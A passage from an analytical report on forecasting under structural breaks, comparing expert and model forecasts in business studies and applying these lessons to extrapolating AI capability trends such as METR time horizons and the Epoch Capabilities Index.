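An analyst can also make the model itself less vulnerable to breaks, but each method has a drawback. The simplest is to fit the model only to recent data. This excludes old data that no longer apply, but it leaves fewer observations, so the estimates are noisier.

Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, show that some data from before a break can still be worth keeping. Suppose an analyst wants to estimate the level of a series whose noise has a standard deviation of 1. If she uses n₁ observations from before a shift of size d and n₂ from after it, her estimate adds this much to the mean squared error of the forecast:

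(n₁/(n₁ + n₂))²d² + 1/(n₁ + n₂)

The first term is the squared bias from the old data, and the second is the variance from a small sample. Using only the four observations since the break gives a total of 0.25. If the shift was only 0.5, adding four older observations lowers the total to 0.19. If the shift was 2, adding even one older observation raises it to 0.36. The best window therefore depends on the size and date of the break, which the analyst usually has to estimate.

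The analyst can also keep all the data but give older observations less weight, which is called discounting. Or she can test for a break and refit the model when she finds one. Standard tests need between 5% and 15% of the sample to lie after the break, so they can't detect a very recent one. She can instead use monitoring, which means adding up the model's forecast errors as they arrive and declaring a break when the total passes a limit. This also takes time, because a miss of two standard deviations happens by chance about once in 20 forecasts, so she has to wait for more evidence or accept false alarms.

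Eklund, Kapetanios and Price (2013), in *Robust forecast methods and monitoring during structural change*, tested these remedies on simulated series with at least 100 observations before a possible shift in level. The table gives each method's typical error divided by that of a model fitted to the whole history, so figures below 1 are improvements.

| Method | No break | Shift of 0.4 | Shift of 2.8 |
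|---|---|---|---|
| Latest 20 observations | 1.09 | 1.02 | 0.58 |
| Latest 60 observations | 1.02 | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| Fast discounting | 1.25 | 1.16 | 0.58 |
| Slow discounting | 1.04 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| Monitoring | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Average over all windows | 1.01 | 0.98 | 0.73 |

Fast discounting and the shortest window cut the error most after a large shift, but fast discounting raises the error by a quarter if there was no break. Monitoring doesn't raise the error in a stable series, but it improves the forecasts least after a large shift, partly because the analyst waits five periods after an alarm before giving any weight to a model fitted only to the new data.

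The last method in the table fits the same model to many windows of different lengths and averages the forecasts, so the analyst never has to date the break. It raises the error by 1% when nothing has changed and removes about a quarter of the error after a large shift. Pesaran and Timmermann likewise found that pooling windows raised the error by 2 or 3% when there was no break and worked particularly well when the break was small. For larger breaks, dating the break first often did better, although the estimated dates could be far from the true ones. In samples of 100 observations with a large break after the 75th, the estimated break was at the 62nd on average. When only the size of the noise changed, fitting to the whole history generally gave the best forecasts.

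The test-building team's trend forecasts of 6.4 and 3.4 hours also come from a shorter and a longer window, respectively. Averaging them would protect the team against choosing the wrong window, but it would not add any expert knowledge.

The analyst can also restart the trend from the latest observed value. When Hendry and Clements did this for the British utilities, the sum of squared errors from 1950 to 1965 fell from 263 to 74 for the straight line and from 84 to 59 for the exponential curve. The restarted curve was more accurate than any combination of the two original forecasts. However, any noise in the latest value carries over into the next forecast.

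### Who notices first

Restarting the trend limits how long an expert can outperform the model. In the invented example, restarting doubles the model's mean squared error in stable times, from 1.00 to 2.00. But once one outcome from after the break is known, the error returns to 2.00, whether the break was 2 or 4. Even the expert who perceives the whole break has an error of 2.25, so she is more accurate than the restarted model only between the break and the first outcome that shows it, although averaging their forecasts would still help. After a change in growth rate, she may keep her advantage for longer, because the new pace takes several outcomes to show.

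An earlier paper also called *Forecast combinations*, by Aiolfi, Capistrán and Timmermann (2010), applies the same reasoning to professional economic forecasters. It compares their survey forecasts with those of four kinds of model on 14 US economic variables, at horizons of one to four quarters. Between 1989 and 2006, the average survey forecast was more accurate than every model in 36 of 56 cases. Averaging the survey with the models mostly improved on the models alone, but did not consistently improve on the survey alone.

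These results are consistent with forecasters noticing changes early, but they don't separate this from other advantages the forecasters may have had over the models. In the paper's simulations, breaks explained only part of the success of simple combinations.

Instability therefore makes experts more valuable only if they notice a change before the model reflects it. An AI expert who has tried an unreleased system, or who knows that a benchmark's grading is about to change, has this advantage until the next scores come out. An expert who learns of a speed-up from the same published scores that the analyst uses does not.

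## Experiments and field studies in business, economics and entertainment

Researchers in business and economics have compared models, people and combinations of the two on thousands of known outcomes. The combination is usually the most accurate. But some studies chose how much weight to give the model and the person after the outcomes were known, and few tested what happens when the underlying relationships change.

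### Combinations with fixed weights

*The Accuracy of Combining Judgemental and Statistical Forecasts* (Lawrence, Edmundson and O'Connor, 1986) reports a laboratory experiment in which two groups of people forecast 68 monthly series from the M-competition, a contest between statistical methods. Each group forecast by judgement in two ways, which gave four sets of human forecasts. The researchers combined these with one another and with forecasts from exponential smoothing. The combinations were more accurate than the single forecasts, especially at short horizons and on easily forecast series. Averaging by a fixed rule also did far better than letting people combine the forecasts as they saw fit.

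Blattberg and Hoch (1990), in *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, compared managers' forecasts with those of simple statistical models for the same outcomes in five business settings. Combining the two forecasts was more accurate than using either alone in all five. On average, the combination raised R², the share of variance explained, by 0.09 over the better input, a gain of 16%. They cross-validated the result by fitting the combination to one part of the data and testing it on another, so overfitting is an unlikely explanation.

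Blattberg and Hoch also removed from each manager's forecasts the part that the model's data could account for, and treated the rest as intuition. The lens model equation uses the same remainder, so it gives a rough idea of how much the managers knew. If the 0.09 gain in R² is a 16% improvement, the better input explained about 56% of the variance. If that input was the model, the managers' C was at least 0.45 or so, several times the average of 0.08 that Kaufmann and colleagues cite. R² can hide a bias, though. A manager whose forecasts are always 20% too high can still have a high R², and a planner who takes the plain average of the manager's and the model's forecasts will keep half of that error.

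*Combining SKU-level sales forecasts from models and experts* (Franses and Legerstee, 2009) is a much larger field study, based on records from October 2004 to October 2006 at a pharmaceutical company based in the Netherlands. A program at headquarters forecast each product's monthly sales up to a year ahead, using only past sales. About fifty local experts in 37 countries received these forecasts and then made their own, for between 10 and 85 products per country. For every country and horizon, Franses and Legerstee combined the model's and experts' forecasts, trying weights on the model from 0 to 100% in steps of five points, and kept the weight that gave the smallest error. The best weight was above 0 and below 100% in 89% of the 444 cases, and it averaged between 49% and 55% at every horizon.

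Franses and Legerstee chose each weight on the same sales that they used to score it, so this result supports equal weights less strongly than it appears to. If an expert only added random noise to the model's forecast, the noise would seem to help by chance in about half of all samples, and the search would then give the expert some weight. The real experts received some weight in 94% of cases, so many of them probably knew something useful, although the twelve horizons for one country are not independent tests. Franses and Legerstee also say that the error changes only slightly with the weight, so many of the gains may have been small.

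The best weight on the model also varied widely around the average. In two countries, it was at least 90% at every horizon. In another, it was zero for the first five months and 85% for a year ahead. At short horizons, the best weight on the expert was highest for experts aged about 40, while years in the job, gender and the number of products made no detectable difference. Age and the share of adjustments in the wrong direction together explained at most a quarter of the variation, so the company could not have used them to set accurate weights.

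### Adjustments that are too large

The pharmaceutical experts received the model's forecasts before making their own. If an expert starts from the model's forecast, averaging the two forecasts with equal weights halves the expert's adjustment. For example, if the model forecasts sales of 1,000 packs and the expert raises this to 1,200, the average is 1,100. The best weight was about 50%, which suggests that the typical expert's adjustments were twice as large as they should have been.

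At a horizon of one month, the experts moved the model's forecast in the wrong direction in 36% of cases, which increased the error. In 33% of cases they moved it in the right direction but not far enough, and in 26% they moved it past the true value. The experts also tended to be optimistic. Their one-month forecasts were above the model's in 56% of cases, although the model's forecasts were too high about as often as too low.

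McNees (1990), in *Man vs. Model?*, compared four prominent macroeconomic forecasters who adjusted their models with three models that ran without adjustment. The adjusted forecasts were more accurate overall, with important exceptions. One of the unadjusted models extrapolated each variable from its own past. Between 1976 and 1989, the forecasters' typical errors for US output and prices were about 20% smaller than that model's one quarter ahead, but only 9% smaller four quarters ahead.

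These forecasters also had different models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of their judgement. McNees therefore compared adjusted forecasts with the unadjusted output of the same models. The adjustments improved accuracy more often than not, but they were clearly too large, and smaller changes in the same direction would have improved it further.

Not every company gains from adjustment. Legerstee, Franses and Paap (2011), in *Do Experts incorporate Statistical Model Forecasts and should they?*, cite a study of four companies in which adjustments improved accuracy on average at three. They also cite research on many managers in which the model often outperformed the adjusted forecasts. To understand such differences, they split an expert's forecast into three parts:

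expert's forecast = α + β × model's forecast + intuition

An expert who trusts the model and changes its forecast only for special reasons has an α of 0 and a β of 1. Earlier research on sales forecasts had found an average β of about 0.4, so when the model's forecast rose by 100 packs, the expert's tended to rise by only 40. In a survey that Legerstee and colleagues describe, half of the managers who responded did not rely on the model when making their own forecasts. Managers also reported using recent sales, which they knew the model had already used, so they counted those sales twice.

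### Noise and instability

Forecasters often recommend judgement for volatile conditions, but "volatile" can mean either noisy or unstable. Noise is scatter around a relationship that stays the same, while instability is a change in that relationship. If an AI system's benchmark score varies by three points between runs, the benchmark is noisy, but a trend fitted to many systems can still forecast well. If the doubling time of METR's time horizon falls from seven months to four, the trend is unstable even if every measurement is exact.

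Sanders and Ritzman (1995), in *Bringing judgment into combination forecasts*, studied how the value of judgement depends on the variability of a series, so their results are mainly evidence about noise. They compared forecasts based on contextual knowledge, which people gain by working with the products, with forecasts based on technical knowledge of forecasting methods. The contextual forecasts were better to combine with a statistical model, and their best weight in the combination rose roughly linearly with the variability of the series.

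Noise can favour experts when they know what causes some of it. For example, a manager can forecast a jump in sales from a promotion she planned, which a model based only on past sales cannot do. Where people lack such knowledge, noise gives them no advantage. In the experiment by Lawrence and colleagues, combining forecasts helped more on the easier series. Legerstee and colleagues also mention research on company sales in which judgement did not improve accuracy when sales were volatile, and appeared to reduce it.

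Collopy and Armstrong (1992), in *Rule-Based Forecasting*, examined noise and instability separately. Their method starts from four simple extrapolations, including the no-change forecast and a straight line through the whole history. An analyst codes 18 features of a series, such as whether its trend has changed and whether known forces push it up or down. A set of 99 rules then weights the extrapolations by these features. Most of the rules came from recordings of five forecasting experts explaining their reasoning as they worked. One rule gives more weight to the no-change forecast when the recent pattern looks suspicious.

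General Motors' sales are an example of how an analyst's knowledge can change a forecast. Sales fell sharply in 1970, the last year of the data. Collopy and Armstrong suspected an unusual event and learned that a strike had cost the company 20% of its annual sales. After they marked the last observation as unusual and corrected it, the rules gave a very different forecast for the next six years. A purely statistical method might have treated the drop as lasting.

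Collopy and Armstrong tested the method on 90 annual economic and demographic series, using rules they had tuned on other series. Its median error was 13% smaller than that of an equal-weights average at one year ahead and 42% smaller at six years. That average contained only statistical forecasts, so the result supports using expert judgement as an input to a model but does not test averaging a model's forecast with an expert's.

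The advantage depended on the kind of series:

| Condition | Result of rule-based forecasting |
|---|---|
| Little noise | Error 45% smaller than the no-change forecast's; also more accurate than equal weights |
| Much noise | Little better than the no-change forecast |
| No sign of instability, or one | More accurate than equal weights |
| Two or more signs of instability | Slightly less accurate than equal weights |
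| Known forces behind the series | 23% more accurate than equal weights |
| Unknown forces | About as accurate as equal weights |

This breakdown is a weaker test than the one on 90 series, because most of its 126 series had been used to tune the rules. The signs of instability also describe past behaviour, so a series with many old breaks may be stable during the forecast period, and a smooth one may break soon after the forecast is made. These results favour equal weights for a series that has changed often, but they do not show which method works best when a new break occurs.

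In *On the relative importance of linear model and human judge(s)*, Seifert and Hadida (2013) asked 92 music professionals and 88 postgraduate students to predict where pop singles would enter the British and German charts. When a linear model's forecasts were combined with the judges', the best weighting depended on the structure of the task and the judge's expertise, so equal weights were not always best. Adding more judges improved accuracy only up to a point. Hadida (2015), in an account of this research, describes a market of short-lived products and impulsive buyers. Those conditions make a single hit hard to predict, but the study did not test whether people or models adapt better when the relationship between a single's features and its success changes.

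### Experiments that create a break

In the laboratory, researchers can set noise and instability directly. Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen (2011), in *Demand Forecasting Behavior*, asked people to forecast the demand for a product period by period. Two kinds of shock moved demand. Temporary shocks, with a typical size of n, affected one period only, and permanent shocks, with a typical size of c, changed the level for good. The best forecast corrects the previous one by a fraction α of its error:

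α = 2 / (1 + √(1 + 4/W)), where W = c²/n²

More noise lowers α, and more instability raises it. If c and n are both 10, a forecaster should correct by 62% of the last error. If the noise, n, rises to 40, she should correct by only 22%, because most surprises will be temporary. If the instability, c, rises to 40 instead, she should correct by 94%, because most of the changes will last.

Katok, Hyndman and colleagues (2023), in *Replication Report for "Demand Forecasting Behavior"*, repeated two of the six conditions with 135 students in Texas and 139 in Michigan. The table compares the best correction with the average correction they estimated for each group.

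| Condition | Best | Original | Texas | Michigan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable (c = 0, n = 10) | 0% | 39% | 37% | 29% |
| Unstable (c = 40, n = 10) | 94% | 70% | 79% | 79% |

People adapted to how stable demand was, but not enough, so they reacted too much when it was stable and too little when it was unstable. Kremer and colleagues found that these mistakes reduced accuracy more in stable conditions. This matches a rough calculation, in which a forecaster who always corrected by the original participants' percentages would have a mean squared error about 24% above the minimum in the stable condition and about 7% above it in the unstable one.

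This habit can still limit forecast errors if conditions change unexpectedly. Suppose an analyst has tuned a model to a stable series, so that it corrects by only 10% of each error, and the series then becomes as unstable as the one in the second row. The model's mean squared error would settle at about 8,500, compared with about 2,700 for a person who kept correcting by 39% and about 1,800 for a model retuned to the new conditions. People might therefore outperform an outdated model without noticing the change, because they were already overreacting before it.

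O'Connor, Remus and Griggs (1993) tested the claim that people forecast better than models when circumstances change dramatically. They used ten time series with five different kinds of break and two levels of noise. People were significantly less accurate than simple statistical models, both around the break and in the stable stretch after it. They seemed to mistake random movements for signals, especially in the noisier series. The models in this study were simple enough to adapt, so the result does not contradict the example of the outdated model.

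In the experiment in *Predicting in shock*, participants forecast monthly series that had extreme but temporary falls. They changed their forecasts for the next month by much less than the fall. Such caution is right if the fall is temporary, as with the strike at General Motors, but it would lead to large forecast errors after a structural break of the same size.

In these experiments, people had to recognise a change from the numbers, which a statistical test can also do. The results give little reason to trust a forecaster who claims to see a break in a chart, but the experiments did not test forecasters who knew why the numbers had moved, such as a manager who had heard about a strike.

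### What experts should see

An organisation that intends to average an expert's forecast with a model's has to decide what to show the expert first. *Effective judgmental forecasting in the context of fashion products* (Seifert, Siemsen and colleagues, 2015) reports a field experiment on this question with forecasts for new music. People forecasting without a model did best with both historical data and information about the context, but when their forecasts were combined with a statistical one, it was better to show them only the context. This is probably because people who study the same history as the model make similar errors.

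The historical baseline that the Forecasting Research Institute gives its AI panellists is therefore sensible if readers will use the panel's forecast alone. If an analyst plans to average that forecast with a trend, the music experiment suggests that a second group of panellists should answer without the baseline.

The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, ran a much larger test of showing people a model's forecast. Its Hybrid Forecasting Competition covered real events such as oil prices, interest rates, battle deaths and flu cases. Beger and Ward (2018), in *Assessing Amazon Turker and automated machine forecasts in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition*, analysed almost 49,000 forecasts on 156 questions from the first trial. One group saw only the question, another could also see a chart of past data, and a third could see the chart and a model's forecast. Seeing a chart slightly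 improved accuracy, while seeing the model's forecast slightly reduced it.

Problems with the design make both effects doubtful. The organisers brought in paid crowd workers partway through and put them only in the first and third groups. The volunteers who could see charts also did best on questions that had no chart, so they may have been better forecasters. Some charts and model forecasts used wrong data, but people did not appear to make much use of even the good model forecasts. On the ten questions where the model was most accurate, those who had seen its forecast did no better than those who had not.

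The model was more accurate than people on some counts of events. On a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, it scored 0.23 on hacking incidents, compared with 0.32 for the crowd workers and 0.52 for the volunteers. On killings by the militant group Boko Haram, it scored 0.36, compared with 0.50 for the crowd workers and 0.65 for the volunteers. Beger and Ward suggest that people struggled because they would have had to turn raw records into a time series themselves. Forecasters who use AI incident databases face the same difficulty, but there were only two questions of each kind, too few to support a general rule.

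The second trial, in 2019, had a better design. Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues (*Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events*, 2023) randomly assigned 547 paid forecasters to see past data alone, past data with a model's forecast, or an interactive version of the model. Another 538 people forecast on a separate platform without charts or models. On 398 questions, the best combined forecasts from the hybrid system had a Brier score of 0.3065, compared with 0.3398 for the best from the control platform. IARPA lists this 10% improvement among the programme's achievements.

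Benjamin and colleagues recalculated the results with parts of the system left out. Their method of weighting human forecasts, applied to the people on both platforms, produced about 97% of that improvement before they added any model forecasts to the average. Some of those people had seen model forecasts, so this figure understates the models' contribution. On questions with a suitable model, groups who could see its forecast produced combined forecasts with 6% better Brier scores. Adding model forecasts to the average improved the scores by another 2 to 3%. None of these separate effects was statistically significant.

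Seeing a model's forecast helped skilled forecasters but not average ones, perhaps because only the skilled ones knew when to trust it. The interactive version had no clear added benefit, and people rarely used its options.

The models and the best combination of human forecasts were about equally accurate, but they did well on different questions, and their scores had a correlation of only 0.3 across questions. An organisation could gain a lot by knowing in advance which source to trust on a given question. The team found no feature of the questions or the data that clearly predicted this, although late in the trial a machine learning model could predict it slightly better than chance. Until an organisation has many resolved questions of its own, a fixed average of model and expert forecasts is safer than choosing between them one question at a time.

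Models also helped when forecasters were scarce. Benjamin and colleagues removed forecasters at random to simulate a system with too many questions for its forecasters, and accuracy fell less when the average included a model's forecast. But their models had to run automatically, sometimes within hours of a new data source appearing, and their forecasters came from a crowd-work website. The trial therefore cannot show how much AI specialists would gain from a carefully built model.

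### From sales and charts to AI

These fields differ from AI mainly in how often forecasts can be checked against outcomes. A pharmaceutical expert with ten products gets 120 outcomes a year from one-month forecasts alone. An AI forecaster who predicts the year-end best score on ten benchmarks gets ten, and one new system may determine several of them. A company can soon estimate how reliable each expert is, but an AI organisation would need years, which is another reason for it to start by weighting its experts equally.

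AI series are also short. Collopy and Armstrong typically had 15 years of data before each forecast and did not know how their rules would perform with less. METR's series reaches back to 2019, and many benchmarks have useful scores for only two or three years before systems approach the maximum. Frequent releases add data points, but a few years of data can contain only a few breaks in the trend. Rule-based forecasting would suit a series with a clear trend but might not suit one whose growth rate has recently changed.

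The evidence on contextual knowledge probably applies to AI researchers with inside information, who resemble a manager planning next month's sales promotion. Forecasters who read only published scores are more like the participants in the laboratory experiments, so the two groups' forecasts could deserve very different weights.

Advice to make smaller adjustments is less certain to apply to AI forecasts, because McNees and the pharmaceutical study dealt with quantities that seldom double within months. Cotra, for example, adjusted the trend in METR's time horizon upwards and soon thought she had adjusted it far too little.

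## Extrapolating AI capability from past data

Cotra adjusted a trend that METR calculates in two stages. METR first estimates each AI system's time horizon from its successes and failures on a set of tasks, then fits a line through the horizons of successive record holders. The slope depends heavily on which years the analyst includes, and METR has changed both the tasks and the calculation over time. Anyone combining the trend with an expert's forecast therefore has to choose among several versions of it.

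### An exponential fit to time horizons

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes the first stage. METR has about 230 tasks and an estimate of how long a human would need for each. An AI system typically attempts every task eight times. METR assumes that its probability of success on a task of length t is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

and finds the values of h and β that best match the results. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The other parameter, β, measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, for example, the 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours.

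In the second stage, METR takes the systems that set a record on release and regresses the logarithm of their horizons on their release dates:

log₂ h = a + b × date

The slope b is the number of doublings per year, so 1/b is the doubling time in years. An analyst who extends this line assumes that the doubling time will stay constant and that the time a task takes a human will remain a measure of how hard it is for an AI system. Human time is only a rough measure of that difficulty. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, estimated that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for AI systems as a task 4.7 times as long.

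### How much the window matters

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives doubling times for three periods. The last column below takes the 320-minute time horizon that METR measured for Claude Opus 4.5, released in late November 2025, and projects it one year ahead at each doubling time.

| Systems included | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
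| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6 times | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9 times | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 17 times | 93 hours |

Forecasts from the longest and shortest windows differ by a factor of almost five after one year and 23 after two. Averaging the two forecasts gives different results depending on the method. Over one year, averaging the doubling times gives growth of 5.9 times. The geometric mean of the growth factors is about 8, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, and their arithmetic mean is 10.5.

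All of these figures are based on little data. METR had measured only 14 systems on its new tasks, including 11 record holders, and it took the horizons of the oldest systems from an earlier set of tasks. The confidence interval for the doubling time in the middle window runs from 107 to 161 days, which means growth of between about 11 and 5 times a year.

Choosing a window requires a view on why growth sped up. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, another LessWrong post, estimates that time horizons are growing about 10-fold a year, up from about 3-fold before 2024, and predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027. It argues that developers have been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for good results, and that this will become harder once it takes up a sizeable share of their computing budget. An expert forecast can account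 for this constraint, which a regression on release dates omits.

The shape of the curve is also uncertain. The reanalysis fitted four growth curves to METR's data. On a logarithmic scale, one is a straight line (exponential growth), two accelerate and one levels off. They fitted past data about equally well, each with a Brier score of 0.067, but their forecasts differed widely. The curve that levels off almost never reached a horizon of one month. METR prefers the exponential because it fitted the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic curve, and because growth has shown no sign of slowing. These are good reasons to use it for next year's forecast, but they don't rule out a later slowdown, because growth that eventually levels off also looks exponential at first.

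### Checking the trend against 2025

In March 2025, METR put the doubling time at 207 days. An analyst could have extended that pace from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and has a horizon of 60 minutes in METR's January 2026 table. By 24 November, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, her forecast would have been

60 × 2^(273/207) ≈ 150 minutes

METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 is 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. The forecast was slightly less than half that estimate and fell below the interval.

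This is weak evidence that the old trend had failed, because one unusually strong or weak system at the start can determine whether the trend seems to hold. If the analyst had started from OpenAI's o3, which came out in April with a horizon of 121 minutes, the same doubling time would have given 254 minutes by November. That forecast is only a third of a doubling too low and well inside the interval.

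METR also revised its set of tasks in January 2026. The 60-minute figure comes from the revised set, so nobody could have started from it in early 2025. On the old tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 56 minutes, which extrapolates to 140 minutes by November. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes on those tasks, with an interval from 110 to 1,268. The forecast is still about one doubling too low, but it now lies inside the interval.

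The faster doubling time of 88.6 days would have given about 510 minutes, so the 320 minutes in METR's table falls between the two trends' estimates. The midpoint of those estimates on a logarithmic scale, about 275 minutes, is closer to 320 than either estimate. But METR estimated the faster rate from data that included Claude Opus 4.5, so this calculation cannot count as a successful forecast.

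### A line with one break

The Epoch Capabilities Index is easier to extrapolate because it has risen almost in a straight line since 2024. Its scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* describes how Epoch tested whether growth had changed. From 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, it kept the 17 that had the highest score so far. It then fitted two straight lines that meet at a date τ:

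score = a + b × date + c × max(0, date − τ)

Before the date τ, the index grows by b points a year, and afterwards by b + c. Epoch tried 5,000 possible dates for τ, fitted the lines by least squares for each, and kept the date with the smallest total squared error. That date was 8 April 2024, when the fitted growth rate rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The broken line fitted better than a single straight line, even after a penalty for its extra parameters.

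The date of the break is very uncertain, with a 90% interval from March 2023 to August 2024. The interval for the speed-up is also wide, from 1.3 to 3.1 times. Applying Epoch's method to METR's time horizons puts the break in October 2024 and gives a smaller speed-up of 40%. Forecasters who extend the trend after the break assume that it will not change again.

There has been little sign so far of a change in the pace of improvement. Epoch AI's *ECI frontier trend* uses data to 1 September 2026 and covers reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The highest score among these models has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. It rose at a rate of 14.8 points a year in the first eleven months, from o1-mini to GPT-5, and at 14.9 points a year in the next ten, from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5.

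This trend can be checked the same way as METR's. In Epoch's data to December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro held the record with 154.0 points. Cotra was already quoting a rate of 15.5 points a year in January. At that rate, the record would have reached 162.6 on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5, released that day, scored 162.5.

The match depends partly on the date of the check. By 1 September, the extended line had reached 166.1 but no later model had beaten Claude Fable 5, so the error had grown to 3.7 points, or about three months of progress. Epoch had also re-estimated the index in the meantime and lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score by almost a point. The index passed its check more comfortably than the time horizon mainly because the analyst used a growth rate from after the break. At the old rate of 8.3 points a year, the forecast for June would have been 158.6, which is 3.9 points too low.

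Epoch's trend line reaches 169.9 at the end of 2026, close to Cotra's 169. Although the trend is steady, the 90% interval for a model that sets a record then is 166.2 to 176.3, a difference of roughly eight or nine months of progress.

### Stable on one measure, unstable on another

Some of the difference between the two series is measurement error. Claude Opus 4.6 has an index score of 155.0, with a 90% interval 3.3 points wide, or about three months of progress. METR's 95% interval for the same model's time horizon, 5.3 to 66 hours, spans 3.6 doublings, or almost 16 months of progress at one doubling every 131 days. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy", according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Errors that large can hide real changes in growth or create false ones.

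The steadiness of the index may also hide differences between kinds of task. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined the index, METR's horizons, a combined index of mathematics benchmarks and an index based on WeirdML, a machine learning benchmark. It found that all but the WeirdML index had accelerated. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on these conditions in training. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed an acceleration.

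The three measures that accelerated rely mostly on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. Forecasters should be reluctant to assume the same growth rates for work that is harder to grade.

Even two versions of the same index can differ. According to Globaia, METR estimated in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had about doubled. The benchmark trend in that assessment uses Anthropic's own version of the index and includes unreleased models. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an earlier analysis of Anthropic's Mythos model, suggested that Anthropic's internal scores might be too high relative to Epoch's, because the company may optimise more for the benchmarks it uses internally. An expert using the internal figures and an analyst using the public ones could therefore disagree about whether there has been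 a new break in the trend.

### Which curve would have forecast best

*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* also contains the most useful published backtest of these models. Epoch fitted eight curves to the early part of each series, measured their errors on later data, then added one more observation and repeated the process. The curves ranged from a single straight line to a hyperbola that goes to infinity at a fixed date. The main measure of accuracy was the typical error over the following six months.

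On the three measures that accelerated, two lines gave the best forecasts, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, a single line gave the best forecasts. Several curves that bend upwards did about as well on individual measures, so the test does not establish how fast capability will grow.

The backtest probably overstates how well the two-line model forecasts. Epoch AI's first forecasts of METR's horizons used data only up to January 2024, about eight months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models, so nobody could have drawn a separate line for those models at the time. Epoch chose its candidate curves after the change had happened, but a forecaster has to recognise the next important kind of model before it has produced a trend. The test included no human forecasts, so it does not show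 whether experts can do this.

### Benchmarks with a ceiling

For a percentage score, the usual alternative to a straight line is an S-shaped logistic curve:

score = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

L is the maximum score, k sets how fast the score rises, and t₀ is the date when the score reaches half of L. An analyst who knows L can fit the curve with ordinary linear regression, because the logarithm of score/(L − score) increases linearly with time. This assumes that L and k stay constant.

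The logistic curve also follows from a steady rise in ability. For its mathematics index, Epoch models the probability that a system answers a question correctly as a logistic function of the system's ability minus the question's difficulty. If ability grows by the same number of points every year, the expected score on that question traces an S-curve over time. A change in the growth rate of ability changes k. Under this model, if scores on a benchmark would have taken four years to rise from 10% to 90% at the old growth rate of the Epoch Capabilities Index, they would take a little over two years at the new rate. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best systems approach the maximum score.

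The ceiling is hard to estimate from early scores. Suppose that the best score on a benchmark was 20% in the first year and 40% in the second. Three models can match both figures exactly:

| Year | Straight line | S-curve, ceiling 100% | S-curve, ceiling 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 60% | 64% | 60% |
| 4 | 80% | 83% | 72% |
| 5 | 100% | 93% | 77% |

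All three give similar forecasts for the third year, so that year's result would hardly help the analyst choose between them. By the fifth year they are up to 23 points apart. A ceiling below 100% is plausible if some questions have wrong answer keys or cannot be solved with the information given. Someone who has inspected the questions may know this long before the scores flatten, so an expert can improve the model by supplying the ceiling, L.

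The benchmark's publisher can sometimes supply the ceiling too. WeirdML publishes a ceiling and a score for pure guessing, and Epoch uses them to rescale the results. If guessing scores 10% and the ceiling is 90%, a raw score of 70% is three quarters of the way from guessing to the ceiling.

A composite index avoids part of the problem because harder benchmarks can take over as easy ones saturate, but those harder benchmarks have to exist. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports an attempt to measure how long a task OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can do without writing out its reasoning. The model scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, and the logistic fit became less suitable. To get even a rough estimate, the researchers added ten fictitious benchmarks with longer tasks.

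### When the measurement changes

METR's revision of its tasks in January 2026 increased the measured pace of progress. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and modified 53, often because a description was confusing or the scoring was faulty. GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%, while the time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Because the estimates rose for recent systems and fell for old ones, the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 to 131 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, so the two doubling times measure slightly different things.

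At the same time, METR changed its test harness, the software that runs the tasks and gives the AI system its tools. On the old tasks, GPT-4o's measured horizon fell from 9.2 minutes with the old harness to 6.0 with the new one, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 289 to 270. This raised the measured growth from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5 from 31-fold to 45-fold. That increase may be mostly noise, and on the new tasks the two harnesses gave very similar results for the three models METR compared.

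In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. A penalty in the calculation had made the curves too shallow, and removing it cut recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. Other choices matter more for a system near the limit of the tasks, as these estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 show:

| Calculation | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| After the March correction | 12.0 hours |
| With every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | 9 hours |
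| With only the tasks that METR keeps private | 7.2 hours |

The second row is odd because giving the model extra successes shortens its 50% horizon. An AI system occasionally fails a very easy task, and the logistic curve can fit these failures only by becoming shallower, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks. Without the failures, the curve is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length. The same change almost doubles the 80% horizon, to over two hours.

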